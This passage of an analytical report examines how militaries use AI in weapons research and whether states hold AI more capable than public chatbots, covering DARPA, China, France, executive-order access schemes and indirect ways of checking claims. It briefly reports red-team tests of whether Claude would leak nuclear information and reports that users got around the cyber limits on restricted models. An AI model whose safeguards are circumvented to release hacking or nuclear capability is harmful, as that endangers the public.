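4. The measurements update the twin during the flight, and the agent chooses again.

DARPA leaves the method of choosing to the bidders, but there is a standard way to write the problem down. Let $\theta$ stand for the things engineers don't know about the aircraft, such as how its wing bends under load, and let $D$ be the data so far. The entropy $H(\theta \mid D)$ measures how uncertain they still are. A manoeuvre $m$ will produce some measurement $y$, so the agent looks for the $m$ that maximises

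$$H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[ H(\theta \mid D, y) \right],$$

the expected fall in uncertainty, subject to

$$P(\text{safety limit exceeded} \mid m, D) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the risk people have agreed to accept.

Say the twin predicts the load on a wing to within 1% at one speed, 2% at a second and 9% at a third. A conventional plan might test all three. The agent would go straight to the third, unless the chance of overloading the wing there was above $\delta$, in which case it would choose a gentler test that still reduced the 9% uncertainty. Most of the reduction in testing would come from using a measurement at one speed to improve the predictions at nearby speeds.

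People would approve the test and safety plans before each flight and monitor the agent's changes to them. But the safety condition depends on the twin, so a dangerous manoeuvre can look safe if the twin's estimate of its own error is too low.

DARPA aims to cut the number of test points by a factor of ten. It expected work to start in the last quarter of 2026, with 12 months for prototypes and then 18 months to prepare and carry out a campaign on an experimental aircraft. On that schedule, the first real evidence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

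### Materials, engines, aerodynamics and chips

The Air Force Research Laboratory has for years had a robotic system, ARES, that grows materials such as carbon nanotubes from hot gas, measures how they grew, and uses the result to choose the temperature and gas mixture for the next attempt. ARES can run 100 experiments in a day, while a human researcher can run about one, according to AFCEA's *Scientists Pick AI for Lab Partner*. In the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL system revolutionizes research process*, ARES's developer, Benji Maruyama, said he wanted research to become 100 times faster and "100 times smarter".

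Only the first of those is supported by a number, which is a count of experiments. A hundred experiments a day will not produce useful materials a hundred times as fast if most of them explore the wrong conditions. Growth also depends on factors that researchers do not usually treat as settings, such as the humidity of the laboratory and how often they have used the same furnace tube. ARES is also about ten years old and was developed without chatbots, since military laboratories were automating research well before they had language models.

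In manufacturing, the Air Force laboratory worked with Ohio State University and two companies, CapSen Robotics and Yaskawa Motoman, on a robot that shapes metal parts without a human operator. AFMC, the Air Force command that oversees the laboratory, reported in 2023 that the team had demonstrated a prototype at Warner Robins in Georgia, where the Air Force maintains aircraft. This field test put the method closer to use than most of the design software.

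GE Aerospace says its generative design tool can lay out a hypersonic ramjet in seconds while meeting the stated requirements, as reported in Airframer's *GE uses AI to slash hypersonic engine design times* (2026). A ramjet uses its own speed to compress incoming air, so it doesn't need the spinning compressor found in an ordinary jet engine. Engineers have to balance combustion, heat and airflow, and early studies can take weeks or months, according to Military + Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design*. The tool produces a preliminary layout that engineers must still review, and nobody appears to have built and fired an engine from one.

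Similar claims are made about airflow simulation. Mobility Engineering Technology's *GURU Generation 2 Supercomputer Will Accelerate Prototyping Process for Mach 5 Vehicles* describes software that prepares hypersonic simulations in minutes instead of hours or days. That figure comes from the supplier and covers only setting up a simulation, not running it. Bryon Foster, who heads the Air Force laboratory's supercomputing centre, said more modestly that such tools make detailed calculations faster and cheaper. He added that this matters most for conditions, like hypersonic flight, that a test range can't fully reproduce. In those conditions, engineers also have the least test data for checking a simulation.

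*Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development* (Tegler, 2026) reports a supplier's claims about its AI models and doubts about those claims. The supplier, Luminary Cloud, is a California start-up that sells surrogate models for aircraft, submarines and pumps. Its co-founder Juan Alonso told Tegler that the company's software runs a single simulation 100 times faster than older tools, and that the models it trains on those simulations can be accurate to within 1%, depending on the data. Luminary had worked with the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the chip company Nvidia on a nozzle for a spacecraft thruster, but Alonso confirmed that the work had not yet produced any hardware.

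Dan Turner, who leads an AI initiative for nuclear deterrence at Sandia, told Tegler that these models do well on problems close to their training data. An aerospace company with decades of data on winglets, the small upturned tips of wings, could probably get an accurate prediction for a new winglet. For something unlike the training data, Turner said, an error as low as 4% would be astounding. A model advertised as accurate to within 1% may therefore be much less accurate for a new kind of weapon. Sandia is trying such tools in a project called Tungsten Rain, which aims to design a flight test body.

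Some DARPA research aims to make surrogate models less dependent on simulation. A Department of War solicitation describes AutoDIDACTS, a programme to derive design rules and surrogate models for aircraft directly from precise experiments. Surrogates built this way would avoid simulation errors but would require funding for the experiments.

Tegler asked Erica Briscoe, who works on AI for design at DARPA, whether physics models could get military platforms into service much sooner. "That's the dream," she replied. She expects simple parts to come first, partly because the number of possible designs grows so quickly with the number of dimensions. If a part has 10 dimensions and each can take 10 values, there are $10^{10}$ possible designs, and a surrogate that assessed a thousand a second would need about four months to try them all. With 20 dimensions there are $10^{20}$, which would take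 about three billion years. Engineers instead use methods that skip most of the possibilities, but then they can't easily show that the design they found is the best one.

In electronics, DARPA began a programme called IDEA in 2018, which aimed to turn a circuit description into a finished chip layout within 24 hours and with no human help. The programme funded OpenROAD, a free set of design tools that engineers have since used to design manufactured chips. Those chips were mostly simple by commercial standards, and the tools serve civilian designers as much as military ones.

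### China

Chinese weapons designers publish some of their work with AI. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper by engineers at the China Ship Design and Research Centre, which designs warships. They said their software had laid out a ship's electrical systems in a day, a task they thought would take people nearly a year with ordinary tools, and had made no mistakes in more than 400 test tasks. Electrical layout is a much narrower task than designing a warship, and it follows fixed rules, so a computer can check its own attempts as it goes. Only the engineers who built the software are known to have evaluated it.

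Wang Yongqing, a chief designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which develops fighters, said in a 2025 interview with Chinese media that his team had studied how to apply DeepSeek to complex problems in aircraft research. He called the results promising but did not say that DeepSeek had designed any part of an aircraft. Because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its models, a Chinese institute can run one on an air-gapped computer without negotiating with the company. Los Alamos, by contrast, needed an agreement with OpenAI and a delivery under armed guard.

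The widest search for military uses of DeepSeek is probably Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), which drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from the Chinese armed forces in 2025 that referred to DeepSeek's models. Most of what it describes concerns the use of weapons rather than their design. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system built on DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which resembles DARPA's tactics engine more than a design tool. The state arms manufacturer Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself, but did not claim that the model had designed the vehicle.

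*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University study, found 343 contracts for AI equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. It sorted the contracts into seven groups, including autonomous vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare, and simulation and training. None of the groups was weapons design. The records came from military units and from state-owned defence companies, the kind of firm that designs most Chinese weapons. But they covered only purchases that had been made public, and software that a company writes for itself would not appear in them.

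Even less is public about AI in nuclear weapons research. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs Chinese warheads, had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips since 2020 despite a US export ban dating from 1997. The newspaper relied on procurement documents and the academy's own papers, some of which dealt with research that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile. The purchases are good evidence that the academy wanted computing power, but they don't establish whether or how it used AI, because the same chips can run conventional simulations or train neural networks.

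The Chinese record includes published experiments in design and at least one vehicle with a language model on board, but apparently no fielded weapon that AI helped to design and no account as detailed as NNSA's of Aires Tide.

### France, Britain, Russia, Israel and India

Outside the United States, France has the clearest link between a commercial AI company and a weapons laboratory. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the forces and several public bodies access to models from Mistral, a French developer. Those bodies include the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the atomic energy commission, CEA, whose military division designs French warheads. CEA also does a lot of civilian research, and the ministry did not say that warhead designers would use the models.

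Britain published a defence AI strategy in 2022 and set up a Defence AI Centre to help carry it out. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, like its American counterparts, runs large simulations, but no reliable public account shows AI shaping a British weapon.

Russia's defence ministry created a department for AI in weapons in 2022. Sarov, the closed city that houses the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, also has a national centre for physics and mathematics whose research programme includes AI. There seems to be no reliable public information about what Russian weapons designers do with AI.

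Nearly all the reporting on Israel concerns software that helps select targets, rather than research. However, the country's defence ministry opened an AI and autonomy administration inside its research directorate in January 2025. India's defence research organisation has had a laboratory for AI and robotics since 1986, and in 2022 the defence ministry presented 75 military products that use AI. As with the Norinco vehicle, the presence of AI in these products does not show how engineers designed them.

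### The countries compared

The American record is by far the fullest because the United States publishes the most. Its officials testify to Congress, DARPA publicly invites bids, and companies issue press releases about their defence work. This doesn't show that the United States does the most research, since a Chinese or Russian counterpart of ARES could run for years without any outsider hearing of it. The confidence ratings below therefore describe the evidence for each use and do not rank the countries.

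| Country | Best-documented use in research, design or production | Kind of source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Designing a flight test vehicle; automated materials experiments | Official accounts and trade press | High that both happened, low on how much time AI saved |
| China | Laying out warship electrical systems; trials of DeepSeek at a fighter design institute | Designers' paper and interview, through the press | Moderate for the experiments, low for any effect on fielded weapons |
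| France | Access to Mistral's models for bodies that include the warhead designer | Ministry announcement | High for the agreement, low for use in weapons design |
| United Kingdom | No specific design use found; a strategy and an AI centre | Government strategy | Low |
| Russia | No specific design use found; a ministry department and a research centre | Official announcements | Low |
| Israel | No specific design use found; an AI administration in the research directorate | Ministry announcement | Low |
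| India | No specific design use found; a state AI laboratory and 75 products containing AI | Ministry announcement | High for the products, low for use in design |

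## Do militaries have more capable AI than the public?

The public can also use most of the models named so far. Los Alamos runs o3, the three US nuclear laboratories based their joint model on Llama 3, and a Chinese fighter design institute has tried DeepSeek. People who make the lagging-indicator argument would reply that governments disclose only the old models and keep the good ones secret.

### What the argument needs

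The argument rarely appears in full, but it needs four premises:

1. At any given time, somebody has AI well ahead of the public chatbots.
2. Militaries have that AI too, because they built it or because its developers gave it to them.
3. They can use it where people do weapons research, which usually means on a classified network.
4. The lead stays roughly constant, so that a public chatbot shows what the military had, say, two years ago.

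It is hard to find a named person who defends all four for chatbots. The journalist Annie Jacobsen, who wrote a history of DARPA, may come closest. Shuye (2016), in *An Uncensored Look into the Pentagon’s Brain*, quotes her as writing that the agency's work is "10 to 20 years ahead of the technology in the public domain". She was describing DARPA's work in general, years before ChatGPT. If her figure held for language models, DARPA would by 2016 have had something like the public models of 2026, and would have kept them from the nuclear laboratories, which got their first chat tool in 2024. The claim about chatbots mostly circulates anonymously, as in the post *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead*.

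Several publications argue that better AI exists out of public view. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney write that AI companies increasingly keep systems that are considerably ahead of anything the public can use. They cite an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition in 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it was still months from releasing the mathematics model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise treats such internal models, rather than ChatGPT, as the real frontier. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* puts the lead of companies' undisclosed models over public ones at about two months in early 2026.

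But these authors all say the best models are inside companies, and the institute complains that the government may not even know these models exist. The best evidence that anyone has more capable AI than the public is therefore also evidence that militaries don't have it.

"More capable" is ambiguous as well, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different things. It could mean any of these:

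- A state has secretly built a better general-purpose model than any company.
- A state gets companies' models earlier than the public does, or with fewer restrictions.
- A state has better systems for particular tasks, because it can train them on secret data.

### Two cases in which the state was ahead

The argument appeals to people partly because governments used to be ahead of the public in some technologies. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. Each publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out by 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Three MIT researchers published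 essentially the same method in 1977, but GCHQ didn't disclose its earlier work until 1997.

The state was therefore about four years ahead, and it hid this for more than two decades. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), mentions the case as an example of a "technological secret", one that a clever enough outsider could discover without stealing anything.

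The United States kept the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, secret for years. Lockheed flew it in 1981 and the Air Force had it ready for operations in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. The engineering was secret, but the mathematics that helped Lockheed's engineers predict radar reflections came from a paper that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published openly.

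In both cryptography and stealth aircraft, the state had the money and most of the talent. Few people outside government worked on serious cryptography in 1970. Lockheed was a private company, but the government paid for the F-117 and was its only possible buyer, so Lockheed lost no sales by keeping it secret.

Neither condition holds for general-purpose AI. The companies employ the people who train the largest models and earn their money by selling those models to everyone. A developer that gave a model only to the Pentagon would give up most of its customers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, proposes giving the Pentagon a period of exclusive access before each important public release, and accepts that it would have to pay the companies for lost revenue. His proposal would make little sense if the Pentagon already had such a head start.

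In the GCHQ case, Cocks needed an idea and hardly any equipment. A government mathematician could, in principle, similarly find a much cheaper way to train a model and keep it secret, but the state would still need to train a large model with that method to benefit from it.

### Could a state have trained a better model in secret?

In recent years the United States has often outspent the rest of the world on defence research. Pruet and colleagues report that it spent about $78.1 billion in 2016, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. They give the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing as about $140 billion. AI gets only part of that, because the budget also covers aircraft, ships, missiles, satellites and everything else.

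Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, according to a Stanford estimate cited in the paper. In 2025, the largest cloud companies were spending several times that amount on computing infrastructure for AI. Even twice that amount would exceed the Pentagon's spending on all its research. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the private totals include the cost of serving customers as well as training models. The paper was also written by employees of a company that benefits when governments think AI companies are indispensable. But the gap in spending is so large that neither problem changes the result much.

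Computing power allows a more direct check. Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, $C$. If a computer has $N$ chips, each chip can do $r$ operations a second, and the training run achieves a fraction $u$ of that speed in practice, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{C}{N \, r \, u}.$$

Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 reach about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A modern AI chip can do about $10^{15}$ a second at the precision used in training, and 40% is a reasonable value for $u$. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Venado has 2,560 chips suitable for AI work, which gives

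$$T = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{2{,}560 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 15 years. Livermore's El Capitan has about 44,500 comparable chips. Using all of them, the same run would take about $2.8 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, or 11 months.

This rules out Venado, which has existed only since 2024, as the source of a secret model on that scale. It doesn't strictly rule out El Capitan, but the laboratories would have had to devote their largest weapons-simulation machine to training for most of a year, and they were using it for other work, such as the Aires Tide simulations. The estimate also understates the computing they would have needed, because it counts only the final run and not the many experiments developers do first to find out what to train.

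El Capitan could train a smaller model, using a tenth of the computation, in about a month. Adapting a model that somebody else has trained takes far less computation, and the laboratories have already done this with Llama 3. A secret training method could also shorten the run, but it would have to be about 30 times as efficient as the companies' methods to cut Venado's training time from 15 years to six months.

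A state could also have a computer that nobody outside knows about. To finish the run in three months, it would need about 160,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $5 billion, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. That is 3% or 4% of the Pentagon's research budget, so cost alone wouldn't rule out a single secret run by the United States. Staying ahead would be much harder. Elbaum puts the companies' release cycle at four to six months, and a secret project would have to keep matching it while competing with the companies for researchers.

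How agencies behave is better evidence than any of these sums. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products after the company refused to drop two restrictions on their use. About two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a former official as saying that "panic set in". Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US counterpart of GCHQ, argued that losing Mythos would make it far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. Another former official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament".

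The NSA is the most plausible owner of a secret model, because it has long done mathematics in secret and run large computers. If it had a better model than Mythos, its officials would have had little reason to defend their access to Mythos. In August 2026 the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, also said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

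Other parts of the government have behaved similarly. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop reported that NNSA's administrator, arguing for faster procurement, conceded that the government "can no longer set the pace".

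A military could have a secret model that is better than the commercial ones. Secret programmes are compartmentalised, so most officials wouldn't know about it, and buying commercial models would be good cover. But the secret model would then be of no use to the weapons laboratories and agencies that are spending time and money on inferior ones, and the lagging-indicator argument is meant to be about what those laboratories and agencies use.

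It is therefore very unlikely that the United States has secretly built a better general-purpose model than the companies have. Other countries publish less, so the case is weaker there, but their militaries also appear to rely on company models. Chinese military tenders refer to DeepSeek, and France signed an agreement with Mistral. Both countries have less computing power than the United States.

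### Models that companies hold back

Much more evidence supports the idea that states get companies' models earlier or in a less restricted form. Companies almost always use a model internally before they sell it. The America First Policy Institute explains that staff need weeks to train it to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, double the two-month average the institute gives. The mathematics model took even longer, so the gap varies a lot.

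Mythos is a different case because Anthropic held it back on purpose. The public learned of it in March 2026, when Anthropic left unpublished material accessible on its website. The company confirmed the model existed and said it was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Gizmodo's *Leaked Anthropic Model Presents ‘Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks,’ Much to Pentagon’s Pleasure* points out that such a warning also works as advertising. But according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026), Anthropic acted on the warning and let only a select group of approved organisations use the model.

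The public later got Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cyber operations, biology and AI research. Similarly, in September 2026 OpenAI let a small group of testers use the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, while the version sold to the public refused advanced cyber requests.

The NSA has used versions of Mythos on what officials call an "experimental" basis, to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In this case, a security agency has a more capable model than the public. But Anthropic also gave the model to approved organisations outside government, so it isn't a military secret, and the advantage is in hacking rather than designing weapons.

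While the ban on Anthropic's products lasts, most of the American military can't use a strong Anthropic model that is available to paying members of the public. Pentagon officials told the New York Times that they had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that used it. In July 2026 the Air Force ordered many of its largest weapons contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to stand by instead.

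### What Executive Order 14409 gives the government

Since June 2026 the government has had a formal route to models before their release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme with three main steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
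2. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The executive order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss models if big developers decline to take part or if the agencies define "covered" too narrowly.

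The America First Policy Institute sees a larger gap. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so the period may never begin for a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The institute acknowledges that the order lets developers and officials discuss "model(s) under development", but it is unclear whether this gives the government access to them. Commerce Department restrictions left the same gap because they applied only to named models. On 12 June the department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. Reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without facing similar restrictions. The institute wants the government to see any model that outperforms the company's previous best on the classified tests, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

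It is hard to judge how the scheme works in practice. The White House completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that Kosiba did not confirm whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, or whether companies had begun to use the scheme.

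The government does have access to unreleased models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 2026 CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were not yet public, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But the evaluators test how dangerous a model is, and permission to do that for a few weeks does not let engineers at Los Alamos use the model in their work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that CAISI has much less staff and computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

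### Refusals and the nuclear classifier

A public chatbot can look less capable than it is because it refuses to answer some questions, for example about nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested whether they could get Claude 3 Sonnet to give away dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was too sensitive. Anthropic and the NNSA later built a nuclear classifier, a separate program meant to separate worrying conversations on nuclear subjects, such as a request for help with a bomb, from harmless ones, such as a student's question about how a reactor works.

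When a public chatbot refuses a question about implosion, the refusal shows how the company set its safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could have said. Government customers can get the same models with looser settings. Anthropic's Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material, according to NextGen Defense, and the supplier of the model behind Aires Tide adjusted the model's guardrails for national security work. Defence officials want the most advanced models with no restrictions except those in US law, according to a Reuters report relayed in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Wants to Raw Dog the Latest AI Models*.

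A weapons designer may find a slightly older model that answers more useful than a new one that refuses. But this difference in safeguards doesn't support the lagging-indicator argument. If the laboratory and the public have the same model with different settings, the public version shows the laboratory's current general level of ability, at least on subjects that the safeguards don't restrict. The safeguards can also fail. The Commerce Department reportedly acted against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because users could get around the limits on the models' hacking abilities, which suggests that the models still had those abilities.

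### How long it takes to install a model

Early access helps a laboratory only if it can install the model quickly. Suppose the government receives a model $a$ days before the public, and needs $d$ days to get it running where people will use it. Its lead over the public is then

$$L = a - d,$$

and a negative $L$ means that the public is ahead.

For o3 at Los Alamos, $L$ was about minus four months. When the laboratory announced o3 as its new classified model, OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, had already been publicly available for three weeks.

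The delay may be shorter next time. The laboratory spent part of the seven months between the agreement with OpenAI and the announcement moving the whole computer to a classified network. It won't have to repeat that move, and NNSA's classified cloud may make later updates faster.

Intelligence agencies waited longer for GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023. In May 2024 Microsoft said it was offering the model for top-secret networks, but Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that officials still had to accredit it for classified work.

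Even unclassified systems can be slow to deploy. Work on ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified material, began in February 2026. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) says an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it launched around the end of August. The Pentagon describes it as a "familiar commercial experience" for tasks such as planning, logistics and administration. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that staff were getting xAI's Grok on the same platform.

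One Pentagon official, by contrast, told the New York Times anonymously that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. This could well be true if the model came through a cloud service that the department had already approved, though the military would still have received it slightly later than the public. But the official was responding to the charge that the Pentagon is slow, and the newspaper does not say which network the model went on or what people could do with it.

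| Model | When the public got it | When the government got it | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | On offer for top-secret networks in May 2024, not yet accredited | The public, by at least 14 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Running on classified Venado in August 2025 | The public, by about 4 months |
| A version of Gemini | 2026 | Within 4 days, on an unnamed network | The public, by up to 4 days |
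| Claude Mythos | Only as a reduced version, Fable 5 | In experimental use at the NSA by August 2026 | The NSA, in cyber operations |

The same formula can roughly estimate how much the new executive order could change. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week rollout of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. If the government had received a model 30 days before such a rollout, and the public had to wait for it to finish, $a$ would be about 44 days. An agency that could install the model in four days would be 40 days ahead of the public, while a laboratory that needed seven months, or about 210 days, would be more than five months behind. These estimates assume that the government may use a model for its own work while reviewing it, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

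After installing a model, a military still has to integrate it into its work. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology.

States get companies' models with fewer restrictions, and in a few cases they get a stronger model than the public does. Where states have a lead, it seems to be weeks or months long and mostly in hacking. In weapons research, the only case with a known date is o3, where the laboratory was behind the public. The public's position could worsen if more companies follow Anthropic in keeping their strongest models for approved customers. The America First Policy Institute expects the gap between internal and public models to widen for roughly this reason.

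### Systems trained on secret data

States may still be ahead in narrower systems, because they have data that no company can get. The US nuclear laboratories, for example, have the records of their old nuclear tests. A model trained on those records ought to predict the behaviour of a similar warhead better than any public chatbot, even if it performed poorly on general tasks.

Some of the laboratories' work fits this description, including their joint language model, though they have not published evidence that it answers better than a commercial one. Los Alamos National Laboratory has also used Venado to build a large model of how materials break, and reports promising preliminary results in predicting both the pattern of a fracture and the time until it happens. The team next wants to find out whether a model for wider scientific use can learn from experiments and physics simulations.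 AI companies have mostly used text and images. Companies have begun to sell physics models too, but they can't train them on classified measurements.

People sometimes cite Sable Spear, a 2019 operation against illicit Chinese trade in fentanyl, as an example of secret government AI. Bajak reports that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to summarize evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT came out. Compared with human analysts working alone, the operation found twice as many companies and five times as many people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade.

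Sable Spear is only limited evidence for the lagging-indicator argument. The technology came from Rhombus, a Silicon Valley firm that worked with unclassified data, mostly from the internet and the dark web. Generative language models were not secret in 2019 either, since OpenAI published GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that year. Sable Spear shows that an agency can use a new technique before it becomes a popular product, but not that the agency had a better technique than outside researchers. The figures for companies and people also cover the whole operation, so we can't tell from them how much the generative part contributed.

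By 2024, thousands of CIA analysts were using the agency's own generative AI tool, Osiris, which ran on unclassified material and drew on several commercial models. The agency's technology chief told Bajak that the CIA was trying all the major models without committing to one, partly because the best model kept changing. An agency with a better model of its own would have had less reason to keep switching between commercial ones.

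A military may also have secret data without having trained a model on it. *Pentagon’s plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that in March 2026 generative models in classified settings could answer questions about the material they were shown but did not learn from it. The Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train special versions on classified data. Preparing such data can take years. In December 2023, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, asked for proposals for a new type of generative model. In April 2024, its director of innovation said the US government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet.

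Some states probably have better AI than the public for a few narrow military tasks, and weapons laboratories are among the most likely places to find it. The next public chatbot would not close any such gap, because its developer will not have the laboratories' test records either. However, the public evidence is mostly about what data the laboratories hold and how they plan to use it. Nobody has published a test comparing a laboratory's specialized model with a good commercial one on the same weapons problem.

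## How can outsiders check claims about secret military AI?

Tests of secret systems aren't published, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence from spending, equipment, staffing, papers and what people say about the project. Most of this evidence shows that a project exists long before it shows whether the system works.

### Money and contracts

A large enough programme is hard to hide in a budget. During the Second World War, the US government hid the cost of the atomic bomb under vague budget headings. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, still came across the huge plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, and in 1943 the secretary of war had to persuade him to stop asking about it.

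AI budgets are harder to interpret. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. That sum covers whole drones as well as the software that steers them, but excludes AI for maintenance, supply chains and office work. Military bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. Officials also have a reason to label ordinary software as AI when they seek funding.

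A contract usually names a supplier and a purpose, but the publicized sum is often the most the buyer might spend. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for soldiers' headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. Toh and Ayoub report that the partnership produced no effective prototype, and the Army later moved the contract to Anduril. The size of the contract was a poor guide to whether the headsets worked. Procurement notices also leave out whatever the buyer chooses not to publish, as with the Chinese military records.

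### Power, buildings and chips

In 1958 CIA analysts found a Soviet magazine photograph of a power control room in the Urals. They used the network diagram on the wall to estimate how much electricity the region's nuclear plants were using.

Outsiders such as Epoch AI, a research institute, estimate how much power data centres use from building permits and the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs. A modern AI chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws a little over a kilowatt, about as much as an average American home. A secret training run on the largest scale would need about 160,000 chips, so it would use as much power as the homes of a fair-sized city.

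An enrichment plant has one main product, but a data centre of the same size could be training a military model, serving a chatbot or forecasting the weather, and it would look the same from above. A military may not even need its own data centre. German (2026) reports in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks on platforms run by Palantir and Amazon. Data centre owners may also exaggerate their planned capacity to impress investors, while a state that wants to hide its capacity could spread its chips over several sites.

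Chip purchases come closer to identifying the user, but they don't show what the chips are used for. This was true of the restricted American chips that China's warhead designers bought. Export controls also give buyers a reason to go through intermediaries, so the purchases that matter most are the most likely to be missing from the records.

### Staff and scientific papers

A job advertisement can reveal the skills, security clearance and location that a project needs. It is poor evidence of a finished system, because managers advertise for people to do work their existing staff can't. Staff moves are also easy to overinterpret. Jason Pruet, who once ran the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, was at OpenAI by February 2026, when he and colleagues published their paper on international security. His move is evidence of close ties between Los Alamos and OpenAI, its supplier, but both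 had already announced those ties.

Published papers contain more technical detail than any other public source, but researchers usually want credit and funding, so they have reason to present a trial as a success. Unpublished papers are sometimes more informative.

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. In 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that their governments had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

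Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold fission papers in 1940. He could infer this because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and he knew who should have been writing about it. War work on radar might have explained why some of those physicists had stopped publishing, but hardly all of them. His letter was not Moscow's only warning, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

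Outsiders can no longer assume that AI research will normally be published. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published almost nothing about how it had built the model and gave competition as one of its reasons. If companies stop publishing to protect their sales, missing papers are much weaker evidence of a weapons programme.

### Auditors, leaks and official announcements

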